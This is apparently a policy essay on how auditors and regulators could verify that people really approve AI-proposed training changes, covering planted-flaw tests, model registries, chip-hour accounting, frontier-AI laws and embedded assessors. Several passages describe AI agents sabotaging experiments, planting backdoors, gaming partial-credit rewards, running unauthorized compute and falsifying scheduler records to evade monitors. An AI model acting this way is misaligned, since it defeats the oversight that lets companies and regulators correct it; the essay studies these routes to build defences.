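In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, tested the people who review changes to the core (kernel) of the Linux operating system. Under false names, they emailed small patches that each fixed a minor bug while introducing a worse one. Each patch changed fewer than five lines (Wu and Lu, 2020, *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*). If a reviewer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu immediately pointed out the new bug and sent a correct version.

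The test did not establish how many of the bugs reviewers caught. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted Wu and Lu's paper, found that only three of the patches they sent were buggy. Reviewers accepted none of the three, but for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". The Linux Foundation's advisory board wrote that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch (quoted in Sharma, 2021, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). An ignored patch does no harm, but nobody has reviewed it. A laboratory tester should therefore count a flaw as caught only if the approver's refusal identifies it.

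In April 2021 the same research group sent another set of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, assumed that the experiment had resumed and banned the whole university from contributing. The group sent these patches in good faith, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. The IEEE S&P committee had concluded that they broke research ethics guidelines, partly because the reviewers had not consented and a bug could have reached critical software. The committee thought an experiment on a simulated project would have produced evidence at least as good.

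Once people know that some flaws are tests, they may also mistake honest errors for tests, as Kroah-Hartman did. In a laboratory, a researcher who spots a dangerous proposal might assume the tester wrote it and not report it. To prevent this, the tester should promptly tell approvers whether each flaw they catch was planted.

The advisory board had developers re-examine 435 earlier patches from the university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and later patches had already fixed 25 more. So at least 64 patches, or 15 per cent, had passed review with something wrong. One university's patches may not be typical, but this count is better evidence about kernel review than three planted bugs. The re-examination took a lot of work, though. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report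 on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board had thanked for their help.

In the same discussion, another reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff will click. Someone replied that a senior person signs off on such tests and that staff have usually accepted them in their terms of employment. AI laboratories could easily meet both conditions. A company can tell every approver that some proposals will be tests, without telling them which.

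### Reviewing code in the age of AI

Bags and medical papers are not much like proposals to change a training recipe, and there is little direct evidence on how often people catch flaws planted in AI-written code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed code with planted bugs. Each experiment used five short functions with one bug apiece. Some bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Others broke a convention that nobody could infer from the code alone. For example, one function calculated part-year insurance premiums by always dividing by 365 instead of the actual number of days in the year.

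Four models from three families reviewed the code, and their detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. The exact figures mean little because there were only five functions, so each bug changes the rate by 20 points.

The problem in run 417 resembles the insurance bug. The code gives a tenth of a point per test, exactly as the proposal describes, and only someone who knows how models exploit partial credit would object. An approver could catch every textbook error a tester planted and still miss this problem.

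People may also leave the reading to AI. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code in which the AI reviewer found a serious error. Another checked an AI reviewer's criticism with Claude Code. If an AI reviewer catches a planted flaw and the researcher then refuses the proposal, the company's process has worked, but the test shows little about the researcher. The tester should therefore record who or what found each flaw first, and withhold the AI reviewer's comments on some of the proposals with planted flaws.

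### Estimating what got through

Planted flaws can also be used to estimate how many real flaws the approvers missed. Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws in a quarter and the approvers catch 12, or 60 per cent. In the same quarter they catch 30 real flaws. If they catch real flaws at the same rate, those 30 are 60 per cent of the total:

real flaws = 30 / (12/20) = 50

So about 20 real flaws got through.

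This estimate is rough. With 12 catches out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate is 36 to 81 per cent. The calculation also assumes that planted flaws are as hard to catch as real ones.

| Assumed catch rate for real flaws | Real flaws in total | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as for planted flaws | 50 | 20 |
| 81%, the top of the interval | 37 | 7 |
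| 36%, the bottom of the interval | 83 | 53 |
| 30%, if real flaws are half as likely to be caught | 100 | 70 |

Approvers who catch all 60 planted flaws could still have a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent, because approvers who miss 4.9 per cent of flaws would catch all 60 about 5 per cent of the time. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would have to catch all of 299 planted flaws.

These numbers give a better estimate for a company than for a single approver. If the 60 flaws are divided among 30 approvers, each gets two, and an approver who catches both could still have a miss rate as high as 78 per cent. Planting more flaws also leaves approvers less time for real proposals. Adding 60 fake proposals to a quarter's 400 real ones would make 13 per cent of the total fake.

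The tester also has to count refusals of sound proposals. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for a screener, who can stop or pass a bag that is either dangerous or harmless. A researcher who refuses 60 per cent of proposals at random will stop about 12 of 20 planted flaws, so the catch rate is evidence of judgment only if the researcher refuses a much smaller share of sound proposals.

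### Red-teaming and retrospectives

Two of the measures proposed by Chan and colleagues relate to planted flaws. In oversight red-teaming, the company instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The company then reports the percentage of these actions that its oversight catches, overall and by type of task. It does this in a sandbox that copies its real working environment.

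This tests everything that might stop the AI system, including automatic monitors, so a company could score 95 per cent without any researcher reading anything. To test approvers, the company would have to report separately on the attempts that only a person could have stopped. Chan and colleagues add that a sandbox may be unrealistic, and that companies with good results may be the ones that choose to publish them.

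An oversight retrospective uses real defects instead of planted ones. The company randomly samples AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it records what kind of human review the work received, how much AI helped with that review, what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. It can then compare defect rates after quick glances and after detailed audits. If the rates are similar, the detailed audits may be adding little.

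The comparison could mislead, because companies are likely to review their riskiest changes most thoroughly, and those changes may contain more defects to begin with. Assigning the level of review at random for some low-risk changes would help. Recent work also looks cleaner than it is, because people have had less time to find its defects. Chan and colleagues point out that companies may disagree about what counts as a defect, and that later checks won't catch everything. They rate the feasibility of both measures as only low to moderate.

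A retrospective produces a list of defects that got past real approvers, and testers can plant these as realistic flaws.

### Easy flaws, warnings and accidents

Planted flaws may be easier to catch than real ones. In medical peer review, reviewers found about 30 per cent of the major errors Schroter and colleagues planted, while reviewers of real trial reports identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. The two studies counted different kinds of error, so the gap may have other causes. At an AI lab, a planted flaw could stand out because the agent never writes code in that style. The tester can check for this by asking colleagues from another team to pick out the planted flaws from a set that also contains real ones.

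Approvers may also warn each other. A researcher who catches a planted flaw could mention it to colleagues, who would then read more carefully for the rest of the week, making the measured catch rate higher than their usual rate. Spreading the flaws over several months and using each one only once reduces the problem. Unusually long review times on the planted proposals would suggest that someone had leaked them or that they looked odd.

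A planted flaw could also reach a live model. Wu and Lu relied on warning the reviewers in time, which is risky because a run can start soon after approval, as run 417 did after eight minutes. It would be safer to give the scheduler the hash of every planted configuration and have it block those launches, even with a valid signature. The tester would have to keep this list where neither researchers nor agents could read it. The tester should also delete the planted code once the test ends, since an agent might copy it into a later proposal.

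### Why the company should not mark its own test

A company that plants its own flaws can choose easy ones. Results can also look too good without any intent to deceive. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran covert tests in which role players went through airport checkpoints. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated the TSA's own results probably overstated screeners' performance. The TSA was still looking for the cause. In a separate review, GAO found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests had chosen its scenarios largely by professional judgment rather than the agency's risk assessment.

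Records of the results can also be incomplete. According to GAO, airports did not report all their assessments of X-ray operators in any fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. An AI company that reported its planted-flaw results by hand could lose the bad ones in the same way.

A regulator could run the test itself as follows:

1. Its specialists write the flaws, based on defects that got past approvers before, and choose at random which proposals will carry them.
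2. It sends a hash of the full list to an outside timestamping service before the test starts. The company then can't pass off a real careless approval as one of the tests.
3. One or two company engineers outside the research teams put the altered proposals into the normal queue.
4. The scheduler blocks every planted configuration.
5. Two graders who don't know the approvers' names decide whether each refusal identified the flaw.

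The regulator would need a legal right to put false material into a company's systems, and a penalty for anyone who warned the approvers. It would also have to read real proposals to write convincing fakes, which would expose some of the company's most valuable secrets. Finding the specialists may be the hardest part. Few people know how a reward can go wrong in a frontier model, and most of them probably work for the companies the regulator would be testing.

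These tests can't easily reproduce the pressure to approve a real change. When a researcher rejects a proposal with a planted flaw, it shows that they examined that proposal, understood the problem and were free to say no. But the proposal came from an agent, and nobody senior was waiting for the result. The same researcher might sign a doubtful change that the chief executive wanted before a launch. The regulator could plant some flaws in proposals tied to a release date, but the company would lose time on its real schedule whenever the scheduler blocked one of those proposals.

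## How would an auditor know that no step was left off the list?

Planted flaws and oral examinations test approvals that the company has on record. If a company took 410 self-improvement steps in a quarter and declared only 400, no sample of the declared list can include the other ten. To find them, the auditor needs a second list that the company made for another purpose, such as the record of every job its scheduler started.

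Financial auditors trace ledger entries back to invoices to check that the entries are real, and trace invoices forward to the ledger to find missing entries. An auditor of an AI company could look for missing steps by checking the jobs its scheduler launched against the list of declared steps. Suppose the scheduler launched 10,000 jobs in the quarter and the company declared 400 of them as self-improvement steps. If 1 per cent of the other 9,600 were undeclared steps, a random sample of 300 of those jobs would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, for example by noticing that a job labelled "bug fix" had a new reward in its configuration.

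### What a model registry records

A model registry is a company's list of its models, with each one's origin, approvals and permitted uses. The decision log covers approvals and the registry covers the models that came out of them, so an auditor can compare the two. The entry for the model that run 417 produced might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How an auditor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | coder-417 | Find the model in other records |
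| Hash of the weights | Fingerprint of the final checkpoint | Compare it with the files on the company's servers |
| Parent model | Hash of the starting checkpoint | Check that the parent has its own entry |
| Training run | 417, with the configuration's hash | Find the signed approval in the log |
| Chip-hours | 576,000 | Add it to the company's total |
| Approver | The researcher for the run, a manager for internal use | Question them |
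| Permitted internal uses | Programming tests, but no work on training code | Compare them with the agents' session records |
| Date of withdrawal | Blank while the model is in use | Check that nobody loaded the model afterwards |

The parent field is the most useful for finding omissions. Every model has a parent unless the company trained it from scratch. If the parent hash of coder-417 matches no entry, the company has left out at least one model and the run that made it. The company risks being caught if it names a false parent, because an auditor who repeats the first hour of training from that parent will get different weights. But the parent field would not reveal a missing branch, meaning a model and everything trained from it.

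The auditor can find a missing branch by comparing the registry with the model files in the company's storage. Companies often make a compressed copy of a model that runs faster. The copy has a different hash, so it needs its own entry that refers to the original. The software that runs models for staff could also load only weights whose hash is in the registry. An unlisted model would then be much less useful, though a researcher could still run it inside an ordinary experiment.

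### Lists that banks and Chinese companies keep

In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on managing the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as pricing loans and estimating losses (FDIC, 2024). Under the guidance, a bank's inventory should cover models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose and any restrictions on its use, list its components (which may include other models), and name the people who developed and validated it. A variation that needs separate validation should have its own entry, cross-referenced to related variations. Internal auditors should also assess the inventory's "accuracy and completeness", but the passage on internal audit gives no method for finding a model that nobody listed.

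Regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes inventories as "common industry practice", so fifteen years of supervision probably helped make them routine. This suggests that banks keep lists, but it doesn't show that the lists are complete. The new passage on internal audit no longer mentions the inventory. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

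A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so for now the guidance does not cover the kind of model that could help build its own successor. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, says the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of both types of AI.

US federal agencies also have to list their uses of AI. The GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' lists. Some entries lacked required details, such as the stage a project had reached, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. An auditor can find errors like these by reading the list, but reading it won't reveal a use that an agency forgot to include.

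China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has run a registry of recommendation algorithms since 2022, and it later added a separate filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. According to its notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 such services by 31 October 2026 and registered 955 applications that use a model already on file.

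The public entries in China's algorithm registry contained very little information at first. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that one entry described the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo as three kinds of popularity added together and multiplied by a coefficient. Regulators received more, including the names and sources of training data sets and a security self-assessment, but apparently not the code.

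The filing for generative AI is more demanding. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers, reports that companies give officials test accounts before launch and may have to adjust a model several times before officials accept it. The officials are mainly concerned with what the model will say to the public.

Outsiders can check China's list in two ways. First, a product on the market has to display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so any user can notice when the number is missing. Second, outsiders can count the models themselves. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which companies had registered about 45 per cent. Bit Wise points out that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to release them. Comparing a list with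 an independent count can show that entries are missing, but someone still has to find out why.

Neither check works on a model that never leaves the company. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies, says that companies generally don't need to file internal research or tools that only employees use. A Chinese company could therefore use the model from run 417 to build its successor without filing either model, as long as it didn't offer them to the public.

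### Registries inside the frontier laboratories

The large developers presumably have internal catalogues of their models, since any laboratory that starts one training run from another run's checkpoint has to keep track of them. The public evidence for these catalogues is indirect. System cards and risk reports describe models that a company chose to write about. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which covers model development as well as products, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The certifiers check that management processes exist, which makes some form of record-keeping likely but doesn't establish that either company has a complete registry with a named approver for each model.

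A government could require developers to register their models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national registry of frontier models. Developers would report the computing they used for training, retraining and later adjustments, along with each model's size, data, security and test results. They would confirm or update each entry twice a year, and a developer that failed to comply would pay a percentage of its annual turnover as a penalty.

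The registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would miss most of what an approval rule needs. Developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, and keep information up to date only for the most capable model in a family, so many intermediate checkpoints would have no entry. The proposal would enforce registration mainly by requiring customers to use only registered models, which has no effect on a model without customers. Inside a company, software that blocks unlisted weights from loading could enforce registration instead.

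Other proposals deal with internal use directly. In April 2025, the American and British AI safety institutes had no way to track models that companies used only for their own research. Clymer and colleagues, writing that month, suggested continuous evaluations of such models and interviews or surveys of technical staff. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Lifland and others that would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. To check that they had waited, an auditor would need the date of first internal use, which the registry entry above does not include.

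Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors who work inside a laboratory see its code changes, its experiments and how it divides computing among research projects. An auditor could check the list of steps against each of these to look for omissions.

### Balancing the chip-hours

A company with 200,000 chips has 200,000 × 24 × 30 = 144 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Every chip-hour went to something, even if the chip sat idle, so the uses should add up to 144 million. The accounts for an invented month could look like this:

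| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Registered training runs | 52.00 |
| Answering customers | 50.00 |
| Staff and agents using models internally | 18.00 |
| Small experiments that need no registration | 12.00 |
| Idle, faulty or under repair | 10.56 |
| Unexplained | 1.44 |
| **Total** | **144.00** |

An unexplained 1 per cent, or 1.44 million chip-hours, could hide two runs the size of run 417, which took 576,000. To notice a single missing run of that size, the auditor would need an error below 0.4 per cent, though 1 per cent would be a respectable result in many kinds of accounting.

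Checking shorter periods makes an omitted run easier to detect. During its six days, run 417 used 4,000 of the 200,000 chips, or 2 per cent of capacity, which would stand out against an error of 1 per cent. The company could still hide the run by using 1,000 chips for 24 days, or 0.5 per cent of capacity, but it would then get its improved model 18 days later, a real disadvantage in a race with competitors.

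The labelled rows can hide more than the unexplained one. The small experiments add up to nearly 21 runs the size of run 417, and a dishonest company could record a training run as customer service. The auditor therefore has to test each row against something else:

- **Customer service:** the amount of text the company billed for.
- **Idle chips:** the electricity supplier's meter, since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.
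- **Small experiments:** a random sample of the jobs.

The electricity reading is especially useful because another firm has its own copy.

All of this assumes that the company has only 200,000 chips. Any others that it rents elsewhere or keeps at an undeclared site would add computing that is missing from the accounts, and a foreign state would find them even harder to count.

An auditor could measure how well the method works by adapting the planted-flaw test. With senior management's consent, a trusted engineer starts an unregistered run of known size under a false label, and the auditor checks whether the people doing the accounts find it. Repeating this with smaller runs would show roughly how large a run has to be before they notice.

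### Runs that an agent starts on its own

A run can also be missing from the registry because nobody at the company knew about it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers have robust tools to detect when their own AI agents are "egregiously misusing compute", which covers unauthorized training runs, experiments and large amounts of ordinary model use. For example, an agent might use computing meant for experiments to look for ways around the company's monitors.

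They suggest tools such as monitoring systems, limits on the computing an experiment may use, and internal security. The company should also have a plan for restricting an agent's access when it detects something suspicious and, if necessary, shutting the agent down. These measures need to work even against a model that tries to defeat them, unless the company has strong evidence that the model is trustworthy.

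Developers should have all this in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Claude writes over 80 per cent of merged code at Anthropic, so the company may be near or past that point, although code is only part of the work.

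Clymer and colleagues also describe how an agent could tamper with the company's servers so that staff no longer know what code is running on them. They compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. An agent with that much control could falsify the chip-hour accounts by making the scheduler report a busy chip as idle. The electricity meter would still record the power the chip used, as long as the agent can't reach the meter.

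If an agent is hiding the step, the company has every reason to help the auditor, and its staff can search the servers themselves. But the word "egregiously" sets a high bar. A company's tools could reliably catch an agent using 4,000 chips for six days and still miss one using 50 chips for an afternoon.

### Improvements that need little computing

Many ways of making an AI system more capable would not show up in the chip-hour accounts. A small fine-tuning job, which trains an existing model a little further, might use 64 chips for two days, or 3,072 chip-hours. The 1.44 million unexplained chip-hours could include more than 460 jobs of that size.

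In distillation, a company trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Much of the computing can go into producing those answers, which looks like ordinary use of the stronger model and would appear under internal use in the accounts above.

Changing the training data may not change how much computing a run uses. If an agent replaces a third of the programming tasks in run 417 with better ones, the job still takes 576,000 chip-hours. An auditor can see the change only if the configuration identifies the tasks by their hash, as it does in the improved log.

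Some improvements involve no training. An agent can rewrite the instructions that it and its copies receive at the start of each task, build tools, or improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it run tests, keep notes or split a job among several copies. The small model in Soni's demonstration improved in much this way. These changes don't alter the weights or their hash, so a registry of models gains no new entry.

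All of these changes can be self-improvement steps. For new tools and shared instructions, the best second list is the company's code history. An auditor can sample changes to the files that research agents use and look for an approval of each. Instructions in a researcher's private folder would not appear there, so the auditor would have to ask staff about them.

The total effect of these small changes is uncertain. Clymer and colleagues worry about agents that improve rapidly with "little compute", by which they mean less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, so the project could still be enormous. They describe as speculative the idea that AI could improve quickly through software alone. If they are right to worry, the changes that are hardest to list could be among the most important.

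### Where to draw the line

A company can't register everything. If the small experiments in the invented month averaged 500 chip-hours each, the 12 million chip-hours would cover 24,000 jobs, or 800 a day. Requiring a signature for each would mostly produce approvals in name only.

A limit based on size alone would miss better tools and instructions, even if it counted split runs together. The company could instead register each change when it adopts it. A new set of weights would need an entry and an approval before another project trains from it or any agent uses it for research. New instructions or tools would need the same before becoming the default for the company's research agents. Companies adopt changes far less often than they run experiments, and adoption usually leaves a trace because someone has to change a shared file or setting.

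Experiments below the line would still need a limit on their total. If 600 projects shared the 12 million chip-hours equally, each could use 20,000 a month without asking. Hiding a run the size of run 417 would then take the full allowance of 29 projects, which an auditor would probably notice. A named person would approve each project's allowance but not each experiment.

Similarly, the new bank guidance suggests that a bank may only need to identify the models it considers immaterial and watch for changes that would make them important. In a laboratory, the scheduler could record every job automatically, and people would examine only the jobs above the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

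The company should also not decide which changes count as AI-proposed, because it could register run 417 as a researcher's idea and the chip-hours would still balance. Where AI does large portions of most research work, as at Anthropic, a regulator could presume that an AI system proposed every change to a model, its training or its research tools unless the company shows otherwise. The list would then include some changes that people thought of themselves, which would waste some of the reviewers' time, but the company would have much less room to omit a step by relabelling it.

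Under these rules, the agent's morning trial before run 417 would need no signature. If it used 36 chips for three hours, it would take 108 chip-hours from the project's allowance, and the scheduler would record it. The agent could still run dozens of such trials and propose only the best version, and a strict reader of the Beijing rule might not accept that. Lowering the signature threshold enough to prevent this would again require 800 signatures a day.

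## What can regulators and outside assessors see?

An auditor needs access to both a company's scheduler records and its list of self-improvement steps to compare them. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Neither the laws nor the accord appears to require a record that a person approved each AI-driven improvement. Researchers who work inside the laboratories by agreement can see things that most of these laws don't cover, but the laboratories choose much of what the researchers see.

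### The European Union

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So it could ask for the log entry for run 417 and the code for the new reward.

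It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out arguments on both sides. The rules apply once a developer places a model on the market, and the Commission's guidelines include a model "used for internal processes" as an example of this. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that could well describe the model run 417 produces. A recital, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation, also exempts a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes, isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

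Pistillo finds another argument for coverage more persuasive. Companies usually build an internal model into a system, such as a coding agent with tools and permissions. Once staff start using that system, the model should arguably count as placed on the market too. On a similar reading, the Act could apply to a laboratory that trains its models in California if staff in a European office use the agent or the research it produces.

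Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the Commission a report on each covered model. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. For the model from run 417, a sentence stating that the company uses it to propose training changes might be enough. The code doesn't require a list of those changes or the names of the people who approved them. The Commission could request the decision log, but would receive it only if the company had kept one.

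### Three states and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, clearly covers internal deployment. Its strictest rules apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments, normally every three months. The law doesn't give that office a right to inspect the records behind the summary. The attorney general can demand records in an investigation, though California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information.

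SB 53 also requires these developers to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that wrote "a named person must understand and approve every AI-proposed change to training" into its framework would make that rule a legal duty in California. But no company has an incentive to be so precise, and a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" would be much harder to enforce. The penalty is also small. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the computing for run 417 would cost more than that, about $1.15 million.

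New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Its final version largely follows California's law, so it probably covers internal use in the same way. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Large developers must "retain a third party" to check their compliance with the part of the law that requires a published framework (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid reporting problems. If a framework doesn't mention approval of individual changes, the auditor has nothing to check on that subject.

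On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

| Regime | Reaches internal deployment? | What must exist | Who can check, and when |
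|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unsettled | Safety framework and a report on each covered model | The Commission, on request, since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Published framework; summaries of risk from internal use | Emergency office receives summaries every three months; attorney general can investigate |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably | Published framework; incident reports | State officials, from January 2027 |
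| Illinois SB 315 | Probably | Published framework | An auditor the developer hires, every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Covers internal controls | Internal controls and a board committee | An outside auditor, voluntarily |

A company could comply with every row of the table without keeping the 14:02 entry for run 417.

### The promise of employee-like access

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss much of the danger, because a model may cause harm during internal use long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An approval rule is one of those procedures, and testing the model from run 417 would not show who approved the run.

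An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a laboratory for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such assessors on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, break such an arrangement down into seven questions: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem. They recommend:

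- **Scope:** at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended.
- **Access:** the same as employees who do similar work, with a reason for every refusal.
- **Length and timing:** continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- **Terms:** agreed in advance, including the assessors' independence and legal protection.
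- **Publication:** a detailed public report at least every quarter, with narrow rights for the company to redact it.
- **Escalation:** a named senior employee first, then the board, and eventually a government body for unresolved dangers.

Two of the records they want assessors to examine would help check an approval rule. One is the history of agents' permissions, including who requested, approved and reviewed each increase. It would show who had let agents start jobs below 100 chips without asking, but not what the agents did with that permission. The other is a random sample of reinforcement-learning environments, which are the tasks a model trains on and the code that scores them. An assessor who tried to cheat the scoring in run 417 would soon find the program that earns 0.7 with seven answers written into it. The company's own reviewers may miss such flaws. Anthropic has acknowledged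 that some problematic environments got past its reviews and into training.

Companies have reasons to be wary of on-site assessors, who will come across trade secrets unrelated to their work and may find something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, limits on what assessors can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor.

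### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced the first agreements under its pledge, with four organisations, on 16 November, the day California sued it. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and plans to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

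According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to examine code, data sets, unreleased checkpoints and training results, including the model's reasoning and rewards. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

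The limits on talking to staff matter most for an approval rule. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

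Slack messages could be the best evidence available for run 417, because they may include earlier discussions that would explain a one-minute review. A message such as "can someone just approve this" would suggest that nobody had looked closely. The exchange that exposed the claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo also took place on Slack.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but he doesn't think the terms meet Altman's pledge. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that each assessor has different terms and that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams.

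OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. OpenAI had no legal duty to give outsiders access, and four months of access to training records is far more than they had a year earlier. But OpenAI didn't explain in its reply why the terms fall short of what Altman promised two months before.

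### How much six days can cover

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives a sense of how much outside assessors can see on short visits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues.

METR (August 2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents and their peers had exchanged. Three investigators working eight hours a day on site for six days would have had about seven seconds for each, even if they had done nothing else. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results often missed key details,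 were wrong or overconfident, or were hard to understand.

So the investigators faced the same problem as the approver. Someone who signs an AI agent's finding without checking it has approved it only in name. The report was still useful, partly because the investigators disclosed their methods and partly because a person could check its most important claims against a sample of the messages.

The same 144 hours would be enough for about three comprehension audits, since Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits take about 1,000 hours. Apollo's much larger team, with six people for four months, has four times the labour of that 22-audit trial, or enough for about 88 audits. That is close to the 90 that would very probably expose a company where one approval in twenty was nominal. A team of this size could therefore check approvals properly, at least in a single laboratory, but Apollo's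 agreement gives it a different job.

A narrow assignment can also succeed quickly. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing the scheduler's signature check would be narrower still and probably take days.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The November agreements belong near the bottom of that scale because they last for a fixed period and depend on material that OpenAI selects.

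### What the assessors may publish

An assessor who discovers a nominal approval also has to be able to report it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company agreed to release its non-public information, it could have left the project without readers ever knowing it had taken part.

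METR acknowledged that it felt pressure because it depends on good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A single careless approval could easily be left out for the same reasons, since it is hard to prove and looks minor by itself.

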